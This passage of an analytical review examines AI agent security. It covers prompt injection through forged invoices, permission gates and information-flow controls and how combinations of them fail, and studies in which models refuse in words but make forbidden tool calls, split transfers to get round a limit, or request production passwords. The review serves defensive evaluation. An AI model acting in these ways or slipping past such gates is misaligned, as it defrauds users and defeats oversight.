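Two simpler rules need no calculation. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make such an agent send out the private data. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of these attacks. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

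Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check. Property C is wider than Willison's third condition because it includes changes of state, and this matters for the accounts assistant.

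| Version | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes state | Communicates outside | Limit first crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: chats | No | No | No | No | |
| 1: reads invoices and email | Yes | Yes | No | No | |
| 2: remembers suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Rule of Two |
| 3: plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | |
| 4: sends email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lethal trifecta |
| 5: pays suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

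Both results depend on details. Willison counts loading an image or offering a link as outside communication, so version 1 already completes the trifecta if its chat window does either. Meta doesn't say whether an agent's memory counts as state. If memory doesn't count, the assistant first breaks the Rule of Two at version 4. The stricter reading, which counts memory as state, is more useful here because the weakness the forger exploits has existed since version 2.

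The words "within a session" leave a gap. The team could have one session read mail and file supplier details, and another pay from those records without opening mail. If the team trusts its own memory store, the paying session has only B and C, so it satisfies the rule but still pays the forger. To close the gap, the team has to count memory as an untrustworthy input.

Human approval can also fail because, as Meta acknowledges, people may confirm without looking. Someone who sees only a familiar supplier's name and $480 has no reason to refuse, so the request should also show that the account number is new.

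Meta describes its rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. The principle limits how much harm a mistake can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. But least privilege does not rule out the combination in version 5, because the agent's job requires reading invoices, remembering suppliers and paying them.

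A team can apply the principle more narrowly by granting permissions for each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes a new policy for each request before the agent reads any outside material. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox cannot send money. An agent asked to refund last week's payer must first list the transactions, and can then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear on that list. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, these policies would rule out 93–95% of the attacks in AgentDojo. In Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, they would rule out 62–85%, about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools.

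### What the restrictions cost

Tiffany and colleagues report that agents under Sapien completed at most a few percent fewer tasks than unrestricted ones. Other systems reduced task completion more. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, cite results for Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, and CaMeL, which prevents outside data from steering the agent's plan. *SPA* (2026) measured the effect of adding information-flow labels to an agent that plans before it acts. All three results come from AgentDojo, but the set-ups differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

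| Restriction | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | 84% | 77% |
| Flow labels in SPA | 53.0% | 29.0% |

With the labels on, about 53% of SPA's runs stopped at a flow check, usually because output from an untrusted tool was about to enter a tool that accepts only trusted input. A legitimate invoice triggers the same check when its amount goes into a payment. Only four attacks had succeeded without the labels. Adding the labels stopped those four but reduced completion of ordinary work by 24 percentage points.

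More precise tracking lets agents complete more tasks under these restrictions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which events could have influenced each action. Its example rule blocks a message to an outside recipient only if the message depends on both untrusted and secret material. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system was about as secure as one using ordinary flow labels, and the agent completed substantially more tasks.

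Labels also tend to spread, which engineers call label creep. Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it does afterwards carries the label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on thousands of random tasks, without a language model. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

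No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. In the accounts office, a phone call to the supplier could serve a similar purpose by confirming an unconfirmed account, though a forger would then try to get around the call.

Restrictions can make runs more expensive even when the agent still succeeds. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict permissions. The average cost of a run rose to 2.59 times the original on 32 tasks where the permissions broke the usual solution, but to only 1.14 times on 50 tasks where that solution still worked. Before running any agent, a team can try each task's usual solution under the new permissions to find out which tasks will become expensive.

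### Harms that break no rule

These restrictions wouldn't stop an assistant from paying a genuine invoice twice, because the money goes to a confirmed account, is below the limit and involves no forbidden flow of data. Meta says its rule does not deal with agents' mistakes. Tiffany and colleagues list other harms that Sapien doesn't prevent, such as the deletion of the wrong file at a user's request, or an attacker persuading an agent to stop working. Sapien could also miss the forged invoice, because a sensible policy for paying a supplier would require the account number to match the stored record, and the forger's number does match.

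Labels can also be wrong. Doshi and colleagues expect a company to trust the labels on its own tools, but think tools from an open market may need certification. Schneider and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to write the most permissive policy that lets their tool run smoothly, and therefore want a central security team to set minimum standards. *Environment Steering* (2026) used a language model to write its data-flow policies, and acknowledges that some may be too strict or irrelevant, and others too permissive or missing. Such an error affects every configuration at once. If a clerk marks the forger's account as confirmed, the gate will approve it whichever tools are switched on.

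### Testing the gate

Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee requires the monitor to intercept every action before it takes effect and the facts it receives to be true. Both conditions concern how the monitor works with the rest of the agent, so testing the monitor alone cannot show that either is met.

Singh and Srinivasa found a failure of this kind in small experiments with one model. They combined a guard that approved destinations, a sandbox that blocked the network, and a service that delivered approved requests from outside the sandbox. Each part was reasonable, but together they let secrets out because none checked what an approved request contained. Without the delivery service, the strict sandbox leaked nothing, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

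The accounts team would therefore need integration tests for its gate, to check that the invoice reader marks new account numbers as untrusted, that memory keeps the mark between sessions, and that no tool can reach the bank by another route, such as a browser that can open the bank's website. Scripts can run most of these tests without the model. The team has to check for other routes again whenever it adds a tool. It should also log what the gate blocks, since a model that often tries to pay unconfirmed accounts may cause harm somewhere that has no gate.

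## Does a model become less safe when it is given tools?

Suppose the accounts team tested version 0 of its assistant, which only chats, by asking it to approve payments that company rules forbid. It refused every time. Version 5 runs on the same model but has a payment tool. If the model makes the same choices as before and can now carry them out, the team can keep those results and concentrate on testing the tool. But if having the tool also changes what the model chooses to do, the old results are little evidence of how the agent will behave, however many runs they include.

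People who test components need the model's choices to stay roughly the same when tools are added, because the model is the most expensive part to retest. People who test only the complete agent expect those choices to change. Teams that test each addition with the parts it affects need to know whether every new tool requires more runs with the live model. The question matters least to people who rely on restrictions, since their gates work whether or not the model's choices change.

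### A transfer limit, with and without a transfer tool

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested this in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same requests in three set-ups. In the first, the model could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and the bank let forbidden transfers go through in one set-up and blocked them in the other.

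Nobody attacked the models. Some requests were plain, while others added a complication, such as calling the transfer an internal adjustment or describing an emergency. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
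| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in text. In one example, it refused in text to move $2,000 because the sum was over the limit. With the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000, just as the accounts assistant might split a $501 invoice.

These are large differences, but the experiment has several weaknesses. It covers one task and two models that were already old in 2026. It also compares what a model says with what it does. A chatbot with no transfer tool can't break a transfer limit, so Yu and colleagues scored its advice instead, and "I cannot transfer $2,000" is true of a chatbot whatever the limit is. Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of emergencies, exactly the rate at which it broke them with the tool, so in that case there was no visible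 increase. (The paper's abstract says that both models complied perfectly in text, which its own results contradict.)

The sample sizes are also inconsistent. The paper reports 50 runs for each type of request in each set-up, but a published rate of 85% would then equal 42.5 runs. The published rates would fit 100 runs, the number given elsewhere in the paper, perhaps because Yu and colleagues combined the two set-ups with tools.

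### Attempts and effects

An attempt is a forbidden action the agent tries to take, and an effect is one that succeeds. Yu and colleagues report that, on the arithmetic requests, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs where the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs where the bank allowed them. They conclude that testers who count only effects will underestimate the risk.

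The conclusion is sensible, but the 41% effect rate is odd. A bank that allows forbidden transfers should complete nearly all of them, so the effect rate should also be around 82%, and 41% is exactly half of that. If the 100 runs were split evenly between the two banks, and the model made 41 forbidden attempts at each, then only 41 of the 100 runs would end in a completed transfer because the other bank blocked everything. Separate counts for the two banks would show whether this happened, but Yu and colleagues don't publish them.

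Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, provide better evidence that blocking can hide attempts. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools for regulated work such as querying patient records, and mostly asked them to misuse those tools. Some runs had no monitoring, some had silent logging, and in others software blocked forbidden calls. Blocking reduced the share of runs in which personal data appeared in the reply by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. But the share of runs with a forbidden attempt changed by at most 4.5 points, which is within the noise. (The experiment could have missed a real change of up to about 10 points.)

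Whether to count attempts or effects depends on what the team wants to know. A supplier loses money only if a payment goes through, so effects matter most for deciding whether to release version 5 with its present gate. Attempts are more useful for predicting what will happen if the gate has a flaw or a customer switches it off. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude recognised a request as an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The calls would have succeeded if the controls hadn't blocked them.

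However, a blocked call isn't always a bad sign. An assistant that submits a $501 payment and waits for approval is using the system as intended. The team has to decide which attempts are violations before it counts them.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira also compared the model's final reply with its tool calls in the same run. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, but it had also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7% of refusals came with a forbidden call. Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because in most of the fields tested, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden. A model that looked up the records and then declined to hand them over was therefore scored as unsafe.

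Other researchers have seen the same mismatch between what a model writes and what it does. According to *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 34% of harmful calls to a retrieval tool came with a written refusal in the same turn. *Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) describes an agent that refused in its reply but had read a restricted file without the required approval. A tester who reads only the replies will miss these cases. But all of these runs included tools, so they can't show whether tools made the model less safe.

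A model can easily look safe because it is reluctant to use tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs with neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool call 74% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. When only runs with at least one call are counted, all six models did badly, with just 11% to 24% of runs free of forbidden attempts. An accounts assistant has to use its tools to be useful, so the figures for runs with tool calls are closer to what its developers need.

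### Comparisons on newer models

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared matched requests with and without tools on five open models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools. This measure counts changes in only one direction, though. It leaves out requests that the model accepted in chat but handled safely with tools. The results also allow a comparison of the overall rates:

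| Model | Harmful requests not refused in chat | Harmful requests leading to an unsafe call with tools | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

Only Qwen became much worse overall. Three of the five models made unsafe calls on fewer requests than they had accepted in chat. The first two columns don't measure quite the same thing, since a model with tools can still give a harmful answer in text, and Command R rarely called a tool. The requests with tools were also worded differently, because they named the tools to use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone.

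Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, avoided that problem by keeping the user's request the same. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. To find the cause, they added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and measured how well the model's internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They scored this separation as the chance that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

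| Prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| With a description of the agent's role | 0.933 |
| With instructions on using tools as well | 0.891 |
| With the tool specifications as well | 0.740 |
| Full prompt, with the specifications rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| Full prompt, with nonsense words in the original specification format | 0.776 |

A chatbot prompt padded to about the same length as the agent's scored 0.916, so length explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from the code-like format in which developers describe tools, and the meaning of the descriptions mattered much less. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate this format with taking action. If that is right, adding a calendar tool could weaken a model's refusals about as much as adding a payment tool. As a remedy, they had the model first judge each request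 using plain-text descriptions of the tools, which raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 24% to 71% across four models.

Pan and colleagues ran the step-by-step analysis only on small open models, but there is some evidence from larger ones. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports tests of models that accept images as well as text. On all three benchmarks, every model failed to refuse harmful requests more often with tools than without them. The failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers measured refusals both with and without tools, so they weren't comparing what a model says with what it does. The change was much smaller than the one Yu and colleagues found.

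None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) covers thirteen models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, but every model had tools in every run, so it cannot show what difference the tools made.

### Scaffolds that only answer questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that most scaffolding hardly changed average safety scores. The experiment tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four sets of questions measuring social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and whether models refuse the right requests. The models answered the questions in four set-ups, for 60,112 scored runs in total.

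| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Answers in a single call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to count a scaffold as equivalent to the bare model if their scores were within two percentage points of each other. ReAct and the critic met this standard. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

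Part of that drop happened because the scaffold rarely passed the answer options to the calls that handled separate parts of a question. Most questions were multiple choice, but the options appeared in only 8 of 423 such calls in a sample that Gringras traced. The final call, which combined the partial answers, still had the full question. Gringras then restored the options for 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely as a bare model and 157 under map-reduce, and with the options restored it answered 186 safely. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, but none of it for Llama 4.

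An agent that delegates work could lose a safety rule in the same way. If the accounts assistant asks a second agent to "check this invoice" without passing on the rule about new bank details, the second agent can't apply it.

### How the format of a question changes the score

Gringras also asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
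|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge, for comparison | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The format even changed which model scored higher. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice but lost by 60% to 75% on open-ended questions. Some of these gaps may come from the scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open-ended ones. Scoring problems also affected Gringras's first account, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which reported a 16.2-point gap on social bias that was later corrected to 4.8 points.

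Agents rarely face multiple-choice questions, so a multiple-choice safety score may be a poor guide to an agent's behaviour even before the model has any tools.

### Why a small average effect does not justify skipping a test

According to Gringras, the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. Scaffolds still matter, because they can change individual models' results by large amounts in opposite directions, which mostly cancel out in the average. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

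One possible reason is what each model wrote when it split a question into sub-questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 did so about a quarter of the time. When these details appeared, Opus resisted sycophancy in 19% of cases, compared with 46% when they didn't. The figures for Llama 4 were 12% and 36%. So Llama 4 may have improved because it usually left out the opinions it would otherwise have agreed with. This is only a correlation, and the final call included the user's opinions either way. Llama 4's score also started so low that almost any change to its answers would probably have raised it.

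A small share of the variation can also be a serious effect. For yes-or-no results, the share explained by the scaffold is roughly

variance of the scaffolds' average rates ÷ p(1 − p)

where p is the overall rate of safe answers. The four averages in Gringras's experiment have a mean of 73.65% and a variance of about 0.00086, so

0.00086 ÷ (0.7365 × 0.2635) ≈ 0.0044

or 0.4%, close to the published figure. A drop of seven points in one set-up out of four is therefore what 0.5% looks like. With rare failures the number is even more misleading. If one scaffold pays the wrong account in 0.1% of runs and another does so in 1%, the choice between them explains less than 0.4% of the variation, although the second makes ten times as many wrong payments.

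A scaffold's effect can also depend on the instructions inside it, so knowing that it uses a critic is not enough to predict that effect. In a follow-up test, Gringras kept the number of calls the same but told the model more and more forcefully to look for bias. Accuracy on the bias questions fell by 22 points for Mistral Large 2 and 2.3 points for Opus, mainly because the models began to answer that they could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer.

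The experiment's main limit is that its tools were harmless. ReAct had a calculator, a scratchpad and a function for searching the question's text, and the models called a tool in only about a quarter of ReAct runs. The result is good evidence about scaffolds that help a model answer questions, but it doesn't cover tools that can send money or delete files.

### Unsafe rates by tool, and the trouble with judges

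*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in a sandbox, with tools that could do damage. The agents had a command line, files, a web browser and a chat tool for talking to simulated colleagues and customers. GPT-4.1 read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had acted unsafely. Among tasks in which the agent reached the dangerous point, Claude Sonnet 4 was judged unsafe in 49%, the lowest rate of the seven, and o3-mini in 73%, the highest.

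The rates were 59–75% for tasks that involved browsing and 45–70% for tasks that involved messaging. The tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody ran the same task with and without a browser, so this doesn't prove that browsers are more dangerous. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that the amount of text on web pages distracts the model from signs of danger.

Harmless requests caused many of the failures. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 30% of tasks where the user wanted something harmful, but in 86% of tasks where the user meant well. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a company's code because that was a quick way to finish the job. Most of the comparisons with and without tools measure refusals of harmful requests, so they would miss failures like this. They would also miss the forged invoice, since the theft starts with an ordinary request to pay a supplier.

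Each task also had a script that checked the final state of the files, databases and websites. The script could detect only effects, while the judge could also count attempts, and the two methods ranked the models differently. The judge rated o3-mini unsafe in 73% of tasks, the highest share of the seven models, but the script found harm in only 32%, the lowest. Both methods gave 49% for Claude Sonnet 4, but that agreement is partly a coincidence, because in 15% of tasks the script found harm and the judge did not.

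Two human experts then checked 100 of GPT-4o's runs and rated 72% unsafe, twice the 36% that the judge, GPT-4.1, reported. The judge often took an error message as proof that the agent had never reached the dangerous point. It also missed cases in which the agent made unsafe tool calls without agreeing to the request in words. Graders can do much better when they have narrow yes-or-no criteria, as they did in the Singaporean and Korean institutes' tests.

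These errors are a particular problem when measuring the effect of tools. If a judge is better at spotting unsafe sentences than unsafe tool calls, the results will understate how much less safe a model becomes when it can act. Where possible, code should check the tool calls and their arguments directly.

### Answers and actions

Separating scaffolds for answering questions from tools with consequences makes the findings easier to reconcile. In all of Gringras's set-ups, the model's task was still to answer a question, and the average score changed little unless the scaffold damaged the question. The tool studies test whether a model that refuses a request in conversation will also refuse to carry it out with tools, and it often doesn't. The most convincing evidence comes from Pan and colleagues and from the tests on models that accept images, because both measured refusals the same way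 with and without tools. Both found fewer refusals with tools. The size of the effect is much less certain. It ranges from a few percentage points to more than fifty, and the largest figures come from small or older models.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse safety results from a chatbot, and it fits the laboratories' advice to evaluate the model and scaffold together. But the model can still be tested as a component. The accounts team can give it its real standing instructions and the real list of tools, connect those tools to stand-ins, and count the forbidden calls it tries to make. The list of tools has to be close to final, since how it is written may affect the result.

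### An experiment that would settle it

A better version of the transfer experiment would use four set-ups, changing one thing at a time and keeping the wording of the request and the rules the same. In every set-up, the violation would be an order to move more than $1,000, whether in one transfer or several.

| Set-up | What the model can do | What the added step would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Say what should happen | Starting point |
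| Written order | Write an order in a fixed form, which a clerk will carry out | Whether models act differently from how they advise |
| Written order with a calendar tool | The same, with an irrelevant tool in the prompt | Whether tool descriptions weaken the model's caution by themselves |
| Transfer tool | Make the transfer directly | Whether direct power over money changes its choices |

Code could score everything except the advice by adding up the amounts. The researchers would include permitted transfers, because otherwise a model that never pays anyone would get a perfect score. They would report attempts and effects separately. They would compare the blocking and permissive banks only up to the first forbidden attempt, because the model sees different results after that.

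Tests of tools that read documents or web pages need one more control, because these tools also add new material to the prompt. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), a study of web retrieval, includes a condition in which the model gets the same content without using a tool. In the accounts office, testers could likewise paste the invoice into the prompt in some runs and let the assistant open it in others.

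The number of runs depends on the smallest change worth detecting. For an increase in violations from 5% to 10%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real increase, each set-up needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430 runs

Four set-ups would take about 1,700 runs per model. At the prices Bhardwaj reports, they would cost between $50 and $26,000, and short runs like these should be near the bottom of that range.

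If written orders and the transfer tool produce the same rate of violations, developers can test the model before they build the tool, as long as they ask it to write orders rather than give opinions. If the rate rises only with the transfer tool, they should test the model again whenever they add a tool with real consequences. If even the calendar tool raises the rate, they should test the model again after adding any tool, however minor.

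## Do component effects add up, or do some failures need a combination?

A team may know how much each new tool changes the assistant's behaviour by itself. It still needs to know whether the sum of those changes predicts how the assistant will behave with all the tools.

### Additive effects and interactions

Suppose the accounts team counts the test runs that end in a payment to the wrong account. When the assistant has no payment tool, a clerk pays from the draft it prepares. (The figures are invented.)

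| | No payment tool | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| No memory store | 1% | 2% |
| Memory store | 3% | 4% if the effects add up, but 12% in this example |

Memory alone adds two percentage points, and the payment tool alone adds one. The effects are additive if each part changes the result by the same amount whether or not the other is present, which would give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4%. The interaction is how far the real figure departs from that:

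interaction = both − memory only − payment only + neither = 12 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 8 points

The four views lead to different expectations about the bottom-right figure. People who test components expect to calculate it from other measurements. They need to know the rule for combining those measurements in advance, but it doesn't have to be addition, since the methods of Hamlet and Wu multiply. People who test only the complete agent expect such rules to fail too often to be reliable. People who test each addition with the parts it affects expect large interactions to involve few enough parts for a search to find them. A gate in front of the payment tool should bring the figure close to zero whatever the other three figures are.

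Effects can also fail to add up because they overlap. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how much four hazards, including prompt injection, reduced the share of tasks that agents completed. Tested separately, the hazards reduced completion by a total of 67.3 percentage points, but together they reduced it by only 38.2. They probably often broke the same tasks, and a task can fail only once. This overlap makes the combined harm smaller than the sum, so it cannot explain a figure like 12%.

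### All 32 combinations of five components

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu, a data scientist at Amazon, directly tested whether component effects add up. The study measured how well agents answered questions, not how safely they behaved. The five components, each a block of text in the prompt, were planning, tools for searching for information, memory, structured reasoning (a fixed format for thinking through each step) and reflection (an instruction to evaluate each step afterwards).

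Liu tested all 32 combinations of the five components on 100 questions from each of two sets, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require several facts, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how closely their words match the correct answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, scored by the share answered correctly. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old.

| Model and questions | Tools alone | All five | Best combination tested |
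|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA, average of ten repeats | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.233 (tools alone) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.43 (tools, structured reasoning, reflection) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.372 | 0.441 (tools, reflection) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 (all five) |

On HotpotQA, the four extra components made the small model clearly worse but barely changed the scores of the larger Llama and Claude Haiku. This suggests that more capable models are less easily distracted by components they don't need. However, only the first row comes from repeated experiments, and even Haiku is far behind the best models of late 2026.

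### Dividing the credit

Liu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the final score among the components. A component's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components. Five components have 120 possible orders, but two components are enough to show the method. On HotpotQA, the small model scored 0.047 with no components, 0.284 with tools alone, 0.099 with structured reasoning alone and 0.217 with both.

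| Order | Change from tools | Change from structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools first | +0.237 | −0.067 |
| Structured reasoning first | +0.118 | +0.052 |
| Average | +0.178 | −0.008 |

The averages are Shapley values, which always sum to the total gain (here 0.170), even when the effects are not additive. Structured reasoning has a value close to zero, although it helped the bare model and hurt the model that already had tools.

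With all five components, the Shapley values on HotpotQA were +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for structured reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Reflection had a much higher value on GSM8K (+0.065), so a component's value on one kind of task does not reliably predict its value on another.

### How much of the fit comes from tools

Liu then fitted an additive model to the 32 HotpotQA scores:

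score = c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

Each s is 1 if the component is present and 0 if absent, and each w is that component's fixed effect. The model explained 91.6% of the variance in scores across the 32 combinations. Adding a term for every pair of components raised this to 93.7% but made the model worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit. Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive and that developers can assess components independently.

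The 32 published scores show where the 91.6% comes from:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Tools | 86.1% |
| Planning | 3.7% |
| Memory | 1.2% |
| Structured reasoning | 0.5% |
| Reflection | 0.1% |
| Interactions and chance | 8.4% |

Nearly all of the fit comes from the large effect of tools. Tools leave 13.9% of the variance unexplained, and the fixed effects of the other four components explain less than 40% of that remainder. The effect of tools is also partly artificial, because the tools block contained the command for submitting an answer. In the 70B model, tools explain more than 97% of the variance, so an additive model is bound to fit well there too. A team choosing between memory and planning would learn little from either figure.

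Liu also reports evidence that component effects don't simply add up. In 183 of 325 comparisons, a component was more useful, or less harmful, when added to a larger combination than to a smaller one contained within it. In 18 of the 20 largest differences, the component was harmful in the smaller combination but helpful in the larger one. But these comparisons used one run of each combination, and Liu's repeat runs weaken the evidence. In the single run, adding reflection to tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212, while adding it to planning, tools and structured reasoning raised the score from 0.147 to 0.254. Averaged over ten repeats, reflection lowered both scores, from 0.233 to 0.193 and from 0.181 to 0.170.

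A milder interaction remains in the repeats. Adding structured reasoning to tools alone lowered the score by 0.018, and adding reflection instead lowered it by 0.040. If these effects added up, all three together would score 0.175, but they averaged 0.220.

The paper also warns that adding components one at a time can miss the best combination. It says that on GSM8K, adding any one component to tools lowers the score, so a developer would stop at tools alone. This contradicts the published scores, in which adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%, the best result.

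### Harmless skills that do harm in pairs

Safety researchers have found much larger interactions, partly because they looked for them. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,000 public skills for agents and selected 560 pairs whose combined abilities could cause one of eight kinds of harm, such as leaking credentials or destroying files. Three security scanners, which examine one skill at a time, each passed about 98% of the selected skills.

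The researchers gave an agent both skills, unmodified, and asked it to do only the ordinary task. The harm occurred in 17.0% of runs, compared with 3.1% for pairs chosen at random. When they rewrote the skills to be more harmful in combination, the rate rose to 52.3%, and the scanners still passed more than 90% of the rewritten skills.

The researchers chose the pairs for their potential to do harm, so the 17% is not the risk of installing two skills at random. The main results also lack runs with only one skill of each pair, so they don't measure an interaction between the skills. They are still good evidence that scanning skills one at a time is not enough.

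*When Safe Skills Collide* examined 211,575 pairs of individually safe skills and estimated that about 4% could support a harmful sequence of actions. The estimate is rough and depends on 200 cases checked by one person, who had already seen two language models' verdicts.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) did include the missing runs in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. They tested nine models on 150 pairs of skills, where one skill finds information and the other acts. For five of the models, the table shows the share of runs that ended in harm when the request did not spell out the harmful sequence.

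| Model | Neither skill | First skill only | Second skill only | Both skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, the interaction is 48.1 − 0 − 1.6 + 0 = 46.5 points. For both Claude models it is close to zero, although they had the same skills.

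### When the harm is impossible and when the model changes its choice

Part of this interaction comes from how the experiment defined harm. Xie and colleagues counted a run as harmful only if the second skill acted on the same target the first had found, so the first skill alone could never score above zero. Similarly, the accounts assistant can't send money to a forger without a payment tool. A team can often predict this kind of interaction from a list of what each part can do, without running the model.

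Other interactions occur because a new component changes what the model chooses to do with abilities it already has. Xie and colleagues tested this by asking an agent to install a harmful skill, which it was able to do in every run. In half the runs, another skill had first produced a reassuring security review. GPT-5.4 installed the harmful skill in 387 runs with the review and in none of the 401 runs without it. Claude Opus 4.6 installed it in 101 runs with the review and in none without it.

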